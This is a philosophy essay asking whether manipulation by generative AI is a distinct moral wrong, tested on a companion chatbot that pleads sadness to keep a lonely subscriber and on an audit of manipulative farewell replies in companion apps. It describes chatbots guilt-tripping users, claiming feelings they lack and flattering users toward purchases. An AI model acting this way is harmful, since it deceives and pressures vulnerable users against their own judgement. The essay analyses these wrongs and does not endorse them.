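# Whether manipulation by generative AI is a distinct moral wrong

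## The question and the terms it needs

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually consider objectionable. A guilt trip is a standard example. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and until recently few of them studied manipulation for its own sake. It came up in arguments about advertising and in medical ethics, because a patient's consent may not count if her doctor manipulated her into giving it. Robert Noggle recounts this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) and traces much of the current interest to worries about online technology. Chatbots have increased those worries. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce new text, and people now turn to them for company as well as information. According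 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), "AI companion" apps alone have tens of millions of users.

A chatbot is a content system, meaning software that generates or selects what a person reads, sees or hears. Such systems can change what people believe, feel and do. The question is whether some of that influence is manipulation, whether anyone wrongs the user when it is, and whether that wrong differs from familiar wrongs such as lying.

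### The cancellation example

A lonely woman pays a monthly subscription for a companion chatbot. One evening she types that she is going to cancel, and the chatbot replies, "I'll be sad without you." She feels bad about leaving and keeps her subscription.

The same words could have reached her in at least four ways:

- In the employee case, a member of the firm's staff types them to keep a paying customer.
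- In the instruction case, the firm has told the model to plead sadness whenever a user mentions cancelling.
- In the training case, the firm trained the model to make conversations last longer. Sad pleas had that effect, so training made them more common. Nobody at the firm intended them.
- In the chance case, the model's output varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and this time a sad sentence came up. Its power to keep customers has nothing to do with why it appeared.

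The woman reads the same sentence and feels the same way in all four cases. If the wrong lies entirely in what happens to her, the cases are morally alike. If it lies in the intentions behind the message, the training case and the chance case are hard to classify, because nobody intended the plea.

Firms build chatbots in stages. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the process, a developer first exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model until it captures the patterns in the examples. Nobody writes rules for its replies. The developer then tunes the model, often by having people judge its outputs and rewarding the kinds they prefer. Finally, a deployer, which may be a different company, turns the model into a product, typically by adding a system prompt, which consists of instructions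 in ordinary language that the model receives along with the user's messages. A chatbot can therefore behave in ways that the firm never described to anyone, and several organisations may have influenced a single sentence it produces.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which case they are looking at. The nearest real parallel concerns goodbyes rather than cancellations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six companion apps. In 200 trials for each app, they prompted GPT-4o to act as a human user, let it exchange four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one of six tactics that the researchers class as emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. About a fifth of the manipulative replies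 implied that the user's departure would hurt the companion, which is very close to the plea in the example. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

These numbers show that commercial products ordinarily produce such messages, at least when the "user" is simulated. They cannot show that the messages wrong anybody, because the researchers drew up the six categories themselves and counted the messages that fit. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimising the model, from developers' prompts or from fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common it is. The audit found no such messages from Flourish, which suggests that a firm's choices make a difference, but Flourish is only one app and the audit does not identify those choices.

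### Three questions in one phrase

The phrase "distinct moral wrong" combines three questions that can have independent answers. One is whether manipulation is a wrong over and above lying, coercion and harm. We can test this with a version of the employee case that involves none of those other wrongs. The employee writes under his own name and really will be sad, so he tells no lie. The woman can cancel with one tap, so he has not coerced her. The fee is small and she enjoys the following month, so she is no worse off. But he mentions his sadness only because it works, and he waits for the hour when he knows she is loneliest. If something still counts against what he did, manipulation looks like a wrong of its own.

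Someone could object that this isn't manipulation, because a friend's sadness is a real, if small, reason to stay. Or they could accept that it is manipulation but deny that it is wrong. On Sophie Gibert's reductive view, which Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so its defenders would ask which right the employee has infringed. Harm seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Noggle observes that few philosophers, if any, defend the claim that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, and that people still argue about well-meant manipulation even when everyone agrees that it benefits its target.

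Another question is whether anything changes when a system produces the message. Michael Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generative systems invite people to experience their output as if an agent had produced it, even if they don't believe the system is conscious. That would explain how the plea can move a woman who would say that software has no feelings, but it does not settle the moral issue. The difference between the employee and the model might be one of amount, because a firm can put the plea in front of every wavering subscriber at almost no cost, while no employee could write to them all. That could make manipulation by chatbots much worse without making it a new sort of wrong. There might also be a difference in kind, if a manipulator must have aims, or at least some attitude towards the person, and a model has neither.

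The remaining question is who commits the wrong when nobody intended it. Klenk notes that it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In the employee and instruction cases, there are identifiable people to hold responsible. In the training case, the firm chose what to reward without finding out what the reward would lead to. That looks like carelessness, but whether careless influence can be manipulation is a separate question. In the chance case, there may be nobody to blame at first. But once staff have read the logs, noticed that the plea keeps customers and left it in place, chance no longer fully explains why the next subscriber sees it.

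Someone could consistently hold that manipulation is a distinct wrong, that no model can commit it, and that the firm in the training case still wronged the woman through neglect. Someone else could hold that the model did manipulate her, but that this adds nothing to the wrong of misleading her about its feelings.

### Kinds of influence

Suppose a woman wants her elderly father to stop driving. She could persuade him rationally by showing him the optician's report and the two new dents in the garage door. Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving him reasons and evidence he can assess. She could nudge him by hanging the bus timetable by the front door and keeping the car keys at the back of a drawer. Nudging means steering a choice by how the options are presented, without removing any. She could deceive him by saying that the insurer has cancelled his policy when it has not.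 Deception means causing a false belief and, on the traditional definition, doing so intentionally. Its most familiar method is lying, or asserting what one believes to be false. She could coerce him by threatening to stop paying for the carer he cannot do without unless he hands over the keys. Coercion means getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Or she could turn silent and wounded every time he reaches for the keys, until he would rather stay at home than face her, which most people would call manipulation.

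She means well in all five, so a good aim does not settle which kind of influence she has used.

The line between coercion and manipulation is less clear than the cases suggest. Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, says that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The daughter's sulking is hard to classify by this test because it also removes an option, that of driving while staying on good terms with her. Noggle raises the same difficulty about a man who threatens to withdraw his friendship. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver look at strength instead, and count pressure as coercive when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it. The sad plea is not coercion by either standard, since the woman can still cancel and loses little by doing so. The same is true of the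 most aggressive replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, which they classify as "physical or coercive restraint". In these, the companion's text describes grabbing the user by the arm and refusing to let her go, but a real user could have closed the app.

Deception and manipulation overlap, but they are not the same. The story about the insurer might well count as both, whereas sulking can manipulate someone without any falsehood. A chatbot's plea is harder to classify. If nothing in the model can be sad, the sentence is false, yet the woman may be moved by it without believing it.

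Nudging has produced a long argument about where manipulation starts. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear the first figure. Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other, so choosing the more effective wording is not manipulative. Noggle answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not excuse Jones if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door to make him late for his interview. The same reasoning applies to the cancellation example, where the firm has to show the woman something when she says she is leaving but does not have to show her a plea.

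Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation is any influence between rational persuasion and coercion, because it is too broad. He uses Noggle's example of dressing up for a job interview, which is neither persuasion by reasons nor coercion but does not look like manipulation either. Researchers who want to measure what chatbots do need a narrower definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses one on which a manipulator influences decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason. This excludes dressing up for an interview, but read strictly, the word "deliberately" also excludes the training case and the chance case, unless the model itself can do things deliberately.

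### Grades of wrongness

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrong, the way murder is defined as wrongful homicide. Allen Wood, as Noggle reports, objects that moral argument should identify facts about a situation that give reasons to condemn it, and that a word that already contains the verdict does not help us find them. It is better to be able to call the plea manipulative and then ask whether it is wrong, and how firmly.

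Manipulation could be absolutely, pro tanto or prima facie wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a hard case to show the difference. Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. Irving, an FBI interrogator, can get her to reveal the location by manipulating her. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving must not manipulate her, whatever happens to the city. Hardly anyone accepts this. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, it always counts morally against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it, and here the lives of the people near the bomb presumably do. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong, there is a presumption against it that some circumstances defeat, and in those circumstances the manipulation no longer counts against the act at all.

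Both of the last two views permit Irving to go ahead in the bomb case, but they differ if he also has a second method that is just as quick and involves no manipulation or comparable wrong. On the pro tanto view, he has a moral reason to use the second method instead, while on the prima facie view he has no such reason, assuming that Tonya's plot has defeated the presumption.

Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two. Sometimes the presumption against manipulation fails and there is nothing to object to, as when a play works on its audience's feelings or an athlete fools an opponent with a feint. Where the presumption holds, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, but a sufficiently important end can still outweigh that wrong. This seems the most plausible option because it lets us object to guilt trips without also objecting to feints.

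The choice among these views makes little practical difference in the cancellation example, because the main consideration in favor of the plea is the firm's revenue. The choice matters more if the woman is in danger that evening and the plea keeps her talking until a friend arrives. On the pro tanto view, the plea was justified, but the firm should still prefer honest words that would have kept her talking just as well. On the prima facie view, there may be nothing to regret.

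Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He points to the many small non-rational influences that make social life easier, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go smoothly. But he counts these influences as manipulation, and as Noggle remarks, the more broadly one defines the concept, the less plausible any presumption against it becomes. Cohen's disagreement with Baron may therefore be partly about which acts count as manipulation. It would be enough, to show that manipulation is a wrong of its own without fully refuting Cohen, to find cases in which nobody lies, coerces, does harm or infringes some other right, and in which the way one person influenced another still counts against what he did.

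## Definitions of manipulation, tested on cases

Anyone who argues that manipulation is a distinct wrong first has to say which acts are manipulation. Philosophers usually propose a definition and then look for counterexamples. The definition is too broad if it includes influences that aren't manipulation, and too narrow if it leaves out some that are. Whoever proposed it can then revise it or argue that critics have misjudged the case.

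Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, often compares cases that look alike. She calls it manipulation when a homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that the smell will make buyers keener, but not when a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will bring people in off the street. A good definition should explain the difference.

Testing definitions on cases depends on intuitions, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that only philosophers in rich Western countries may share these intuitions. They also allow that manipulative acts may share no single feature. In that case, they point out, no single moral reason could count against all of them, and the question of whether manipulation is a distinct wrong might need several answers.

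### Bypassing or undermining reason

On the simplest account, a manipulator bypasses the other person's reasoning. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people imagine, a message too brief to notice could send cinema audiences out to buy a Coke, and that would plainly be manipulation. But very little real manipulation works like this. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes Jones, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to attract religious conservatives. His plan needs voters who can reason, because they have to infer from the quotations that he is one of them. On this account, the plea in the cancellation example isn't manipulation either, since the woman reads the sentence, understands it and makes up her mind.

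A looser version counts any influence on a decision that works by something other than reasons. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts" the way a person reaches decisions suggests something like this. This version covers the plea, but also far too much else. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may give a smoker no new information, but as Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are not obviously manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds the example of a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder at a bad moment, and points out that "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on how it is said. If a non-rational manner of speaking were enough for manipulation, all speech would be manipulative.

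Someone could reply that emotions can be rational, so an appeal to justified fear counts as giving a reason. That seems right, but the definition then fails to distinguish manipulative emotional appeals from other emotional appeals, which it was supposed to do.

Many philosophers say that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Gorin's main objection is that a manipulator can leave that reasoning intact. In his example, Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, looks for the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself.

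A defender can answer that Jacques had already made a mistake about what makes life worth living, and that James exploited it. So Gorin offers a case without such a mistake. A man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To make you trust him, he spends the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You were right to take the advice, and you took it for good reasons. Even so, if you read about his plan in his journal a year later, you could reasonably say he had been manipulating you. One might reply that he was only preparing to manipulate you. This reply has some force, but it would sound strange to someone who had just read the journal.

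On Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a manipulator uses a person's reasoning against her rather than bypassing it. He intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Iago, for example, can convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful only because Othello can draw conclusions. The account also seems to fit James, if Jacques really had reason to live. And it can explain one of Barnhill's cases, in which a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. The patient does the right thing, but for the wrong reason, because he does it to please her.

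The man with the journal is still a problem, because his advice led you to do the right things for the right reasons. Noggle raises the more general difficulty that "reasons" could mean what a person herself cares about, what is objectively good for her, or what morality requires. In the cancellation example, if the woman cares about not upsetting her companion, the plea appeals to a reason she already has. But if only facts can be reasons, and nothing in the model can be sad, she is responding to a reason that doesn't exist. The employee's sadness is real, so he interferes with her reasoning only if he gets her to give it more weight than it deserves. Renzo's word "intentionally" also excludes the training case and the chance case, unless a model can have intentions.

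### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. One of Gorin's cases supports this definition. Ms. Jackson, who is ninety and unlikely to live more than six months, demands an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He chooses his wording, telling her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, and she "refuses" it. She hears what he says but doesn't notice that his wording has changed her mind.

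Open manipulation is the obvious counterexample to defining manipulation as hidden influence. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, but he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice might give in even if she knows exactly what he is doing and how.

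Defenders of the account have several replies. Radim Belohrad says that the manipulator has to hide only his real intention. This fits Janice's father, whose real worry is the money, but not the teenager. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to deny his intention plausibly, but nagging doesn't seem to need that either. Jongepier and Klenk mention a third option, classifying open guilt trips as coercion. But Janice can still go to Brazil and put up with her parents' complaints, so this would stretch the concept of coercion a long way. Jongepier and Klenk also suggest that manipulators may only have to *try* to hide their influence, but the teenager doesn't try to.

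The account has trouble with the plea because only part of it is visible. The woman can see the sentence and may guess that somebody wants her to stay. She cannot see that the firm told the model to plead, or that training made sad sentences more common. So the account can condemn the instruction case. But suppose the firm adds a line underneath: "We show this message because it reduces cancellations." Nothing important is hidden any more, so on this account the manipulation has stopped. Yet the woman may feel just as guilty as before and stay for the same reason. The notice makes the firm more honest, but it is hard to believe that it ends the manipulation.

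### Trickery

Trickery accounts model manipulation on deception, but in these accounts the manipulator can produce any faulty state of mind, not just a false belief. In Claudia Mills's early version, the manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. This describes the candidate who quotes Scripture, but the homeowner with the cookies doesn't offer any reason at all. Gorin finds a tension in Mills's view because she also says that manipulators judge reasons by whether they work. Somebody who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one.

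On Noggle's 1996 account, there are ideals for states of mind. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. This handles the cases that defeated the looser bypassing account. If you describe starving children vividly so that a friend will take their suffering as seriously as it deserves, you are appealing to her emotions, but you aren't manipulating her, because you are trying to improve them. Barnhill makes the same point with a second story about Janice, in which she has embezzled money and her father spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels as guilty as she did about Brazil, but here the guilt is appropriate, and her father hasn't manipulated her.

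Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but still too broad. If Janice's father secretly gave her ecstasy to make her agreeable, her emotions would fall short of the ideal, but Barnhill wouldn't call that manipulation. She therefore requires the influence to act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions. She also excludes plain lies and simple intimidation, and admits that this may look ad hoc. In another of her cases, a political adviser tells a president that starting a war would get him re-elected. This encourages the president to be appallingly selfish, yet it seems to be advice rather than manipulation. So she adds that the person influenced must fall short of the ideal in a way that is typically not in their interest, or probably not in their interest on this occasion.

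Cohen thinks manipulation can leave a person's state of mind sound. In one case, a beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop, and then approaches the father, who has his hand in his pocket and his children watching. The father often gives to charity and believes in setting an example, so he acts on his own values when he gives. Some people will say the beggar manipulated him, and others will say the beggar chose a good moment, as any fundraiser would. Nagging and emotional blackmail are stronger counterexamples, because nearly everyone calls them manipulation and they often trick nobody.

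On Noggle's 1996 account, whether the plea is manipulative depends on what its author thinks. An employee manipulates the woman if he thinks his sadness is a poor reason for her to stay, but not if he sincerely believes it is a good one. Staff who instruct a model to plead while believing that it feels nothing are trying to produce sympathy they consider misplaced. In the training case and the chance case, there may be nobody whose ideals we could consult. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the state of mind is objectively faulty. By that standard her sympathy is equally misplaced in all three chatbot cases, although Hanna also requires the influence to be intentional.

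### Pressure and weakness

Nagging suggests defining manipulation by pressure instead. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it. She could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but refusing would be awkward, so she agrees. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify this as manipulation, which they place between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most.

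The account explains sulking and peer pressure well, but it doesn't cover Ms. Jackson, who felt no pressure from the words "10 percent". Most philosophers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. Cohen also doubts that the kinds of influence form a scale. A millionaire's offer of a million dollars for your shoes may be much harder to refuse than a gang member's threat to beat you up unless you hand them over, but only the threat is coercive.

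Like the doctor's behaviour, the plea makes leaving more uncomfortable without preventing it. The woman feels the same pressure in all four versions, but Kligman and Culver require the pressure to be "deliberate and calculated", which would exclude the training case and the chance case.

Joel Rudinow's definition, from one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation (1978), covers both trickery and pressure. Manipulating someone, on his definition, means influencing them by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In his best-known case, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife tries to seduce him into staying. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she admits it at once. She deceives nobody and her influence isn't hidden, so the hidden-influence account wouldn't count this as manipulation. Rudinow's definition correctly counts it as manipulation because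 she is relying on a desire that she expects him to be unable to resist.

Both halves of the definition may be too broad. In an example from Cohen, Smith is in a bad mood and wants to avoid a conversation, so he falsely tells a stranger that he has no idea where the market is. He has no plan for the stranger and no interest in how the man's mind works, so it seems odd to call this lie manipulation. The employee who waits until the woman is loneliest is clearly playing on a weakness, but a firm that shows the same plea to every departing customer is relying on ordinary sympathy. If sympathy is a weakness, any charity that asks for help is playing on one too. Otherwise, the firm's plea counts as manipulation only because it is deceptive.

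Noggle adds that an "or" does not explain what the two halves have in common.

### Manipulation as causing mistakes

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that all manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery leads someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. Pressure leads someone to act from weakness of will, that is, against their own better judgement.

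In the earlier case, a daughter sulks whenever her father reaches for the car keys. If her sulking really makes staying at home his best choice, he makes no mistake by staying, and Noggle does not count the sulking as manipulative pressure. If he thinks driving is worth putting up with her sulking but gives in because he can't face it just now, he acts against his own judgement, and she has manipulated him.

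The obvious objection is that both versions look manipulative. Cohen uses a case of this kind, from Barnhill, against Noggle. You and your partner are discussing whether to go camping, and you would rather not. Your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. You correctly decide that going is now better than disappointing them, so your partner has pressured you into going without causing you to make a mistake.

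Barnhill replies by distinguishing manipulating a person from manipulating the person's situation. Your partner changed the situation so that giving in became the right response, and a definition of manipulating persons doesn't have to include that. But Barnhill has no account that covers both, and Cohen objects that there is no sharp line between the two. His objection is reasonable, because much of the argument about nudges concerns people who rearrange a choice without speaking to the chooser.

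The mistake account gives different verdicts on two women who read the same plea. One still thinks she ought to cancel but can't bring herself to do it. The message reminds the other how much she enjoys the conversations, and she decides they are worth the fee. Only the first acts against her better judgement, though the second may have made a different mistake if she also believes the chatbot would miss her. Distinguishing the two cases this way is sensible, but it makes the account hard to apply to a firm that sends one message to a million people and never learns why any of them stayed.

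### A concept without a definition

Cohen draws a more radical conclusion from these failures, that no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. He thinks we recognise manipulation by a practical understanding that we must have before we can use any definition.

Cohen's most useful argument for this concerns Gorin's later account, which lists conditions that can each make an influence manipulative. One is that the influencer gives someone a good reason but is not moved by it himself. Cohen tests this condition on David, who wants Dina's friend to come to a party and hopes that Dina will bring her. In one version, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that there will be useful people to meet. In the other, he seeks her out, knowing that she is attracted to him, and tells her the same thing. Cohen sees manipulation only in the second version.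 Yet David has the same ulterior motive in both, and none of Gorin's conditions depends on who began the conversation.

Cohen describes manipulation by a cluster of features instead of defining it, and Noggle lists them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Manipulators treat a person rather like a mechanism to operate. They typically intend this, get into the target's head, exploit her psychological vulnerabilities and conceal what they are doing. The effects are often unwelcome to her, and the influence departs from what we would expect in the situation. An act can have more or fewer of these features, and most come in degrees, so manipulation has no sharp boundary. Felicia Ackerman suggested a similar view in 1995.

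A better definition may still be possible even though the existing ones fail, and Cohen says he wants to expose difficulties more than to refute anyone. Noggle thinks we should try seriously to find what unifies manipulation before concluding, reluctantly, that nothing does. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announce an issue devoted to Cohen's and Noggle's theories, with commentaries by four other authors to follow in March 2027. Vague boundaries may not matter much in practice. Jongepier and Klenk borrow Sophie Grace Chappell's comparison with geologists, who study mountains without a strict definition of a mountain.

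The cluster account suits the cancellation example because it doesn't require a yes-or-no answer. The case of the employee who waits for the loneliest hour has nearly all the features, and the instruction case has most of them. The training case lacks the intention but may still exploit loneliness in a way the woman can't see. The chance case lacks even more of the features. But one feature depends on "what we would expect", and if that means what usually happens, a sad goodbye becomes less manipulative as more companion apps adopt it. Cohen would have to say that the relevant expectations concern how people ought to treat each other, which brings a moral judgement into the concept.

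### A definition for generative AI

People who build and test chatbots need a definition that they can apply to text. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer one. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Susser was also among them. They treat persuasion as a broad category that includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. An output is manipulative, on their definition, if it meets three conditions:

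1. The system generates and communicates it in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, which are mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It does so in ways likely to "subvert or degrade the cognitive autonomy, quality, and/or integrity" of the user's decision-making.

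El-Sayed and colleagues introduce manipulation with Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, on which it is intentional and covert, but their own three conditions mention neither intention nor covertness. They acknowledge in a note that Klenk has offered counterexamples to covertness, but still consider it important. They adopt the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, and add misrepresentation from the trickery accounts. One advantage of this change is that open guilt trips can count as manipulation. Another is that nobody has to discover what a model or a firm intended. The plea is manipulative in all three chatbot cases, including the chance case, if it is likely to keep the woman subscribed, misrepresents the model as sad and makes her decision worse.

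The definition also inherits the counterexamples to the accounts it draws on. In a chatbot version of the journal case, the chatbot gives excellent advice for six months because its owner plans to sell recommendations once users trust it. None of the advice misrepresents anything or exploits a bias, so none of it counts as manipulative under the definition, however calculating the plan. The definition can also fail to cover open pressure. If a chatbot repeats a request every ten minutes, a user may give in because that is the sensible way to get some peace, as it was in the camping trip case.

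Gorin describes a doctor who words a statistic so as to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that the patient, on reflection, thinks best. The wording exploits a bias but improves the decision, so under the third condition it isn't manipulation. Gorin considers it manipulation, though not wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues might accept this disagreement, since they want to prevent harm. But their definition depends heavily on the third condition, because almost any choice of words exploits some mental shortcut. To know whether the wording "degrades" a decision, we need a standard for good decisions, just as Renzo needs to say which reasons count.

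Lies that don't manipulate are a further problem, and chatbots' unintentional errors make it worse. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man that the pharmacy closes at eight, and he arrives to find it shut. The answer misrepresented a fact, changed what he did and lowered the quality of his decision. If that is enough for manipulation, every error that affects a decision in this way is manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues could reply that "misrepresenting" means more than being wrong, but the natural way to explain the difference is to mention an intention to mislead, which their definition avoids.

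A rough definition is enough for some purposes. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) accepts that no single definition exists and proposes an understanding that captures many cases: influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Barnhill argues in later work that applied ethics should identify the particular feature people complain about and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. For the plea, that would mean asking separately about the false sadness, the use of loneliness and the undisclosed motive. This is good advice for anyone writing a test or a rule, but it leaves open whether those three complaints describe one wrong or several.

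### Three chatbot outputs

The accounts differ most visibly on outputs that contain no falsehoods. Suppose a smoker asks about his cough, and a chatbot accurately describes severe lung disease in terms that frighten him into quitting. In a second conversation, a chatbot tells a user that someone with her excellent taste deserves the premium plan. She recognizes the flattery and its purpose, and enjoys it anyway. In a third, a user asks which toaster to buy, and several would suit her equally well. The chatbot recommends one and gives only true reasons, but doesn't mention that the toaster's maker pays the chatbot's owner.

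Under the hidden-influence account, the toaster recommendation is manipulation and the flattery is not, so a rule based on this account would mainly require disclosure. Disclosure would not stop the flattery from working, because it works even though the user sees through it. The judgments below assume that any intention an account requires is present.

| Account | Accurate but frightening health warning | Open flattery | Undisclosed product preference |
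|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No; he understands it and thinks about it | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes, so far as the fear moves him | Yes | No; the stated reasons are true and relevant |
| Using her reasoning against her (Renzo) | No, if the fear fits the danger | Yes, if it leads her to pay for a bad reason | Unclear; the toaster suits her, but she may trust the advice too much |
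| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes |
| Bad reasons disguised as good (Mills) | No | Doubtful; the reason is bad but the disguise is thin | No, unless the advice also passes as impartial |
| Falling short of ideals (Noggle 1996) | No, if the fear fits the danger | Yes, if it aims at undeserved pride | Yes, if it aims to make her think the advice impartial |
| Pressure | No; the danger comes from smoking, not from the chatbot | Only if it makes refusing awkward | No |
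| Deception or playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | No, unless ordinary fear is a weakness | Yes, if it plays on vanity | Yes, if the silence deceives her |
| Causing mistakes (Noggle 2025) | No, if the fear is proportionate | Yes, if she pays against her better judgement | Yes, if it works by making her think the advice impartial |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Far from the clear cases | Closer; it works on her vanity, but openly | Closer; it is concealed, but exploits no special vulnerability |
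| Mechanism-based definition for generative AI | No, unless the fear makes his decision worse | Yes, if it exploits a bias and makes her decision worse | Yes, if leaving out the payment misrepresents the advice and makes her decision worse |

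## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Several of the definitions in the table apply only if somebody intends something. With a chatbot, that requirement leads to three claims that all look plausible but cannot all be true:

- Manipulation requires an intention.
- Content systems have no intentions.
- Content systems sometimes manipulate people.

Philosophers call this an inconsistent triad. We have to reject at least one of the claims, but each is hard to give up. Many philosophers, including Renzo and Hanna, include intention in their definitions of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later definition of Gorin's, on which manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". Most people would say that a program that produces likely text doesn't intend anything. Yet people say, apparently sincerely, that an app manipulated them into staying up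 until two in the morning.

### People who manipulate without meaning to

A widow wants her son to come home for Christmas. On the phone she mentions her bad hip, then his father's empty chair, then how few Christmases she may have left, and she carries on with whatever makes him waver. She hasn't given any thought to how she is getting her way, and she hasn't decided to make him feel guilty.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarises Marcia Baron's view that manipulators must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it, but need not be aware of any intent to manipulate.

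Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. If she is manipulating them, manipulation does not require a conscious intention.

Someone could reply that Joan has an unconscious intention. We could test this by asking whether she would keep giving presents if her relatives stopped feeling guilty. If she wouldn't, their guilt is part of why she gives. We can call that an unconscious intention, but we have learned only that her behaviour continues because of its effect on other people, and this could also be true of a chatbot's sentences.

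Still, the widow wants her son at home, and Joan presumably wants attention. These cases make it hard to believe that manipulators must plan to manipulate, but they don't show that something that wants nothing could manipulate.

### The people behind the system

The easiest way to keep the intention requirement is to say that content systems never manipulate anyone, and that people use them to manipulate others. Klenk gives the example of a fraudster who uses generative AI to write a text message that seems to come from a child in distress. The fraudster manipulates the parent, and the software is no more a manipulator than his phone is. The instruction case, in which staff tell the model to plead, looks much the same.

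Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) are not satisfied with this answer in *Manipulative Machines*. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of their argument, explains why with an imaginary engineer at Instagram. He builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, and he measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm learns to show Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others are disgusted but can't look away. Something seems to have manipulated at least the disgusted viewers, but the engineer had no idea this would happen.

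The defender can answer with Baron's account. The engineer wanted to hold people's attention and did not ask what would hold it. Klenk takes a more ordinary example from Harry Brignull's work on deceptive design. Some software tests several versions of a web page on visitors and automatically adopts the most successful one. A site owner who switches it on to increase sales may end up with a page that tricks his customers, even though he did not choose the trick. Klenk thinks we can say that the owner acts manipulatively, because he did not care how the page increased sales.

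That seems right about careless designers, but it makes manipulation depend too heavily on their care. Suppose the engineer had spent a year testing the algorithm, had consulted psychologists and had found nothing wrong before it learned to show the videos. He would no longer be reckless. The viewers would see the same videos for the same reason, and it would be odd if his diligence meant that nothing had manipulated them. (It might mean that nobody is to blame, but that is a separate matter.)

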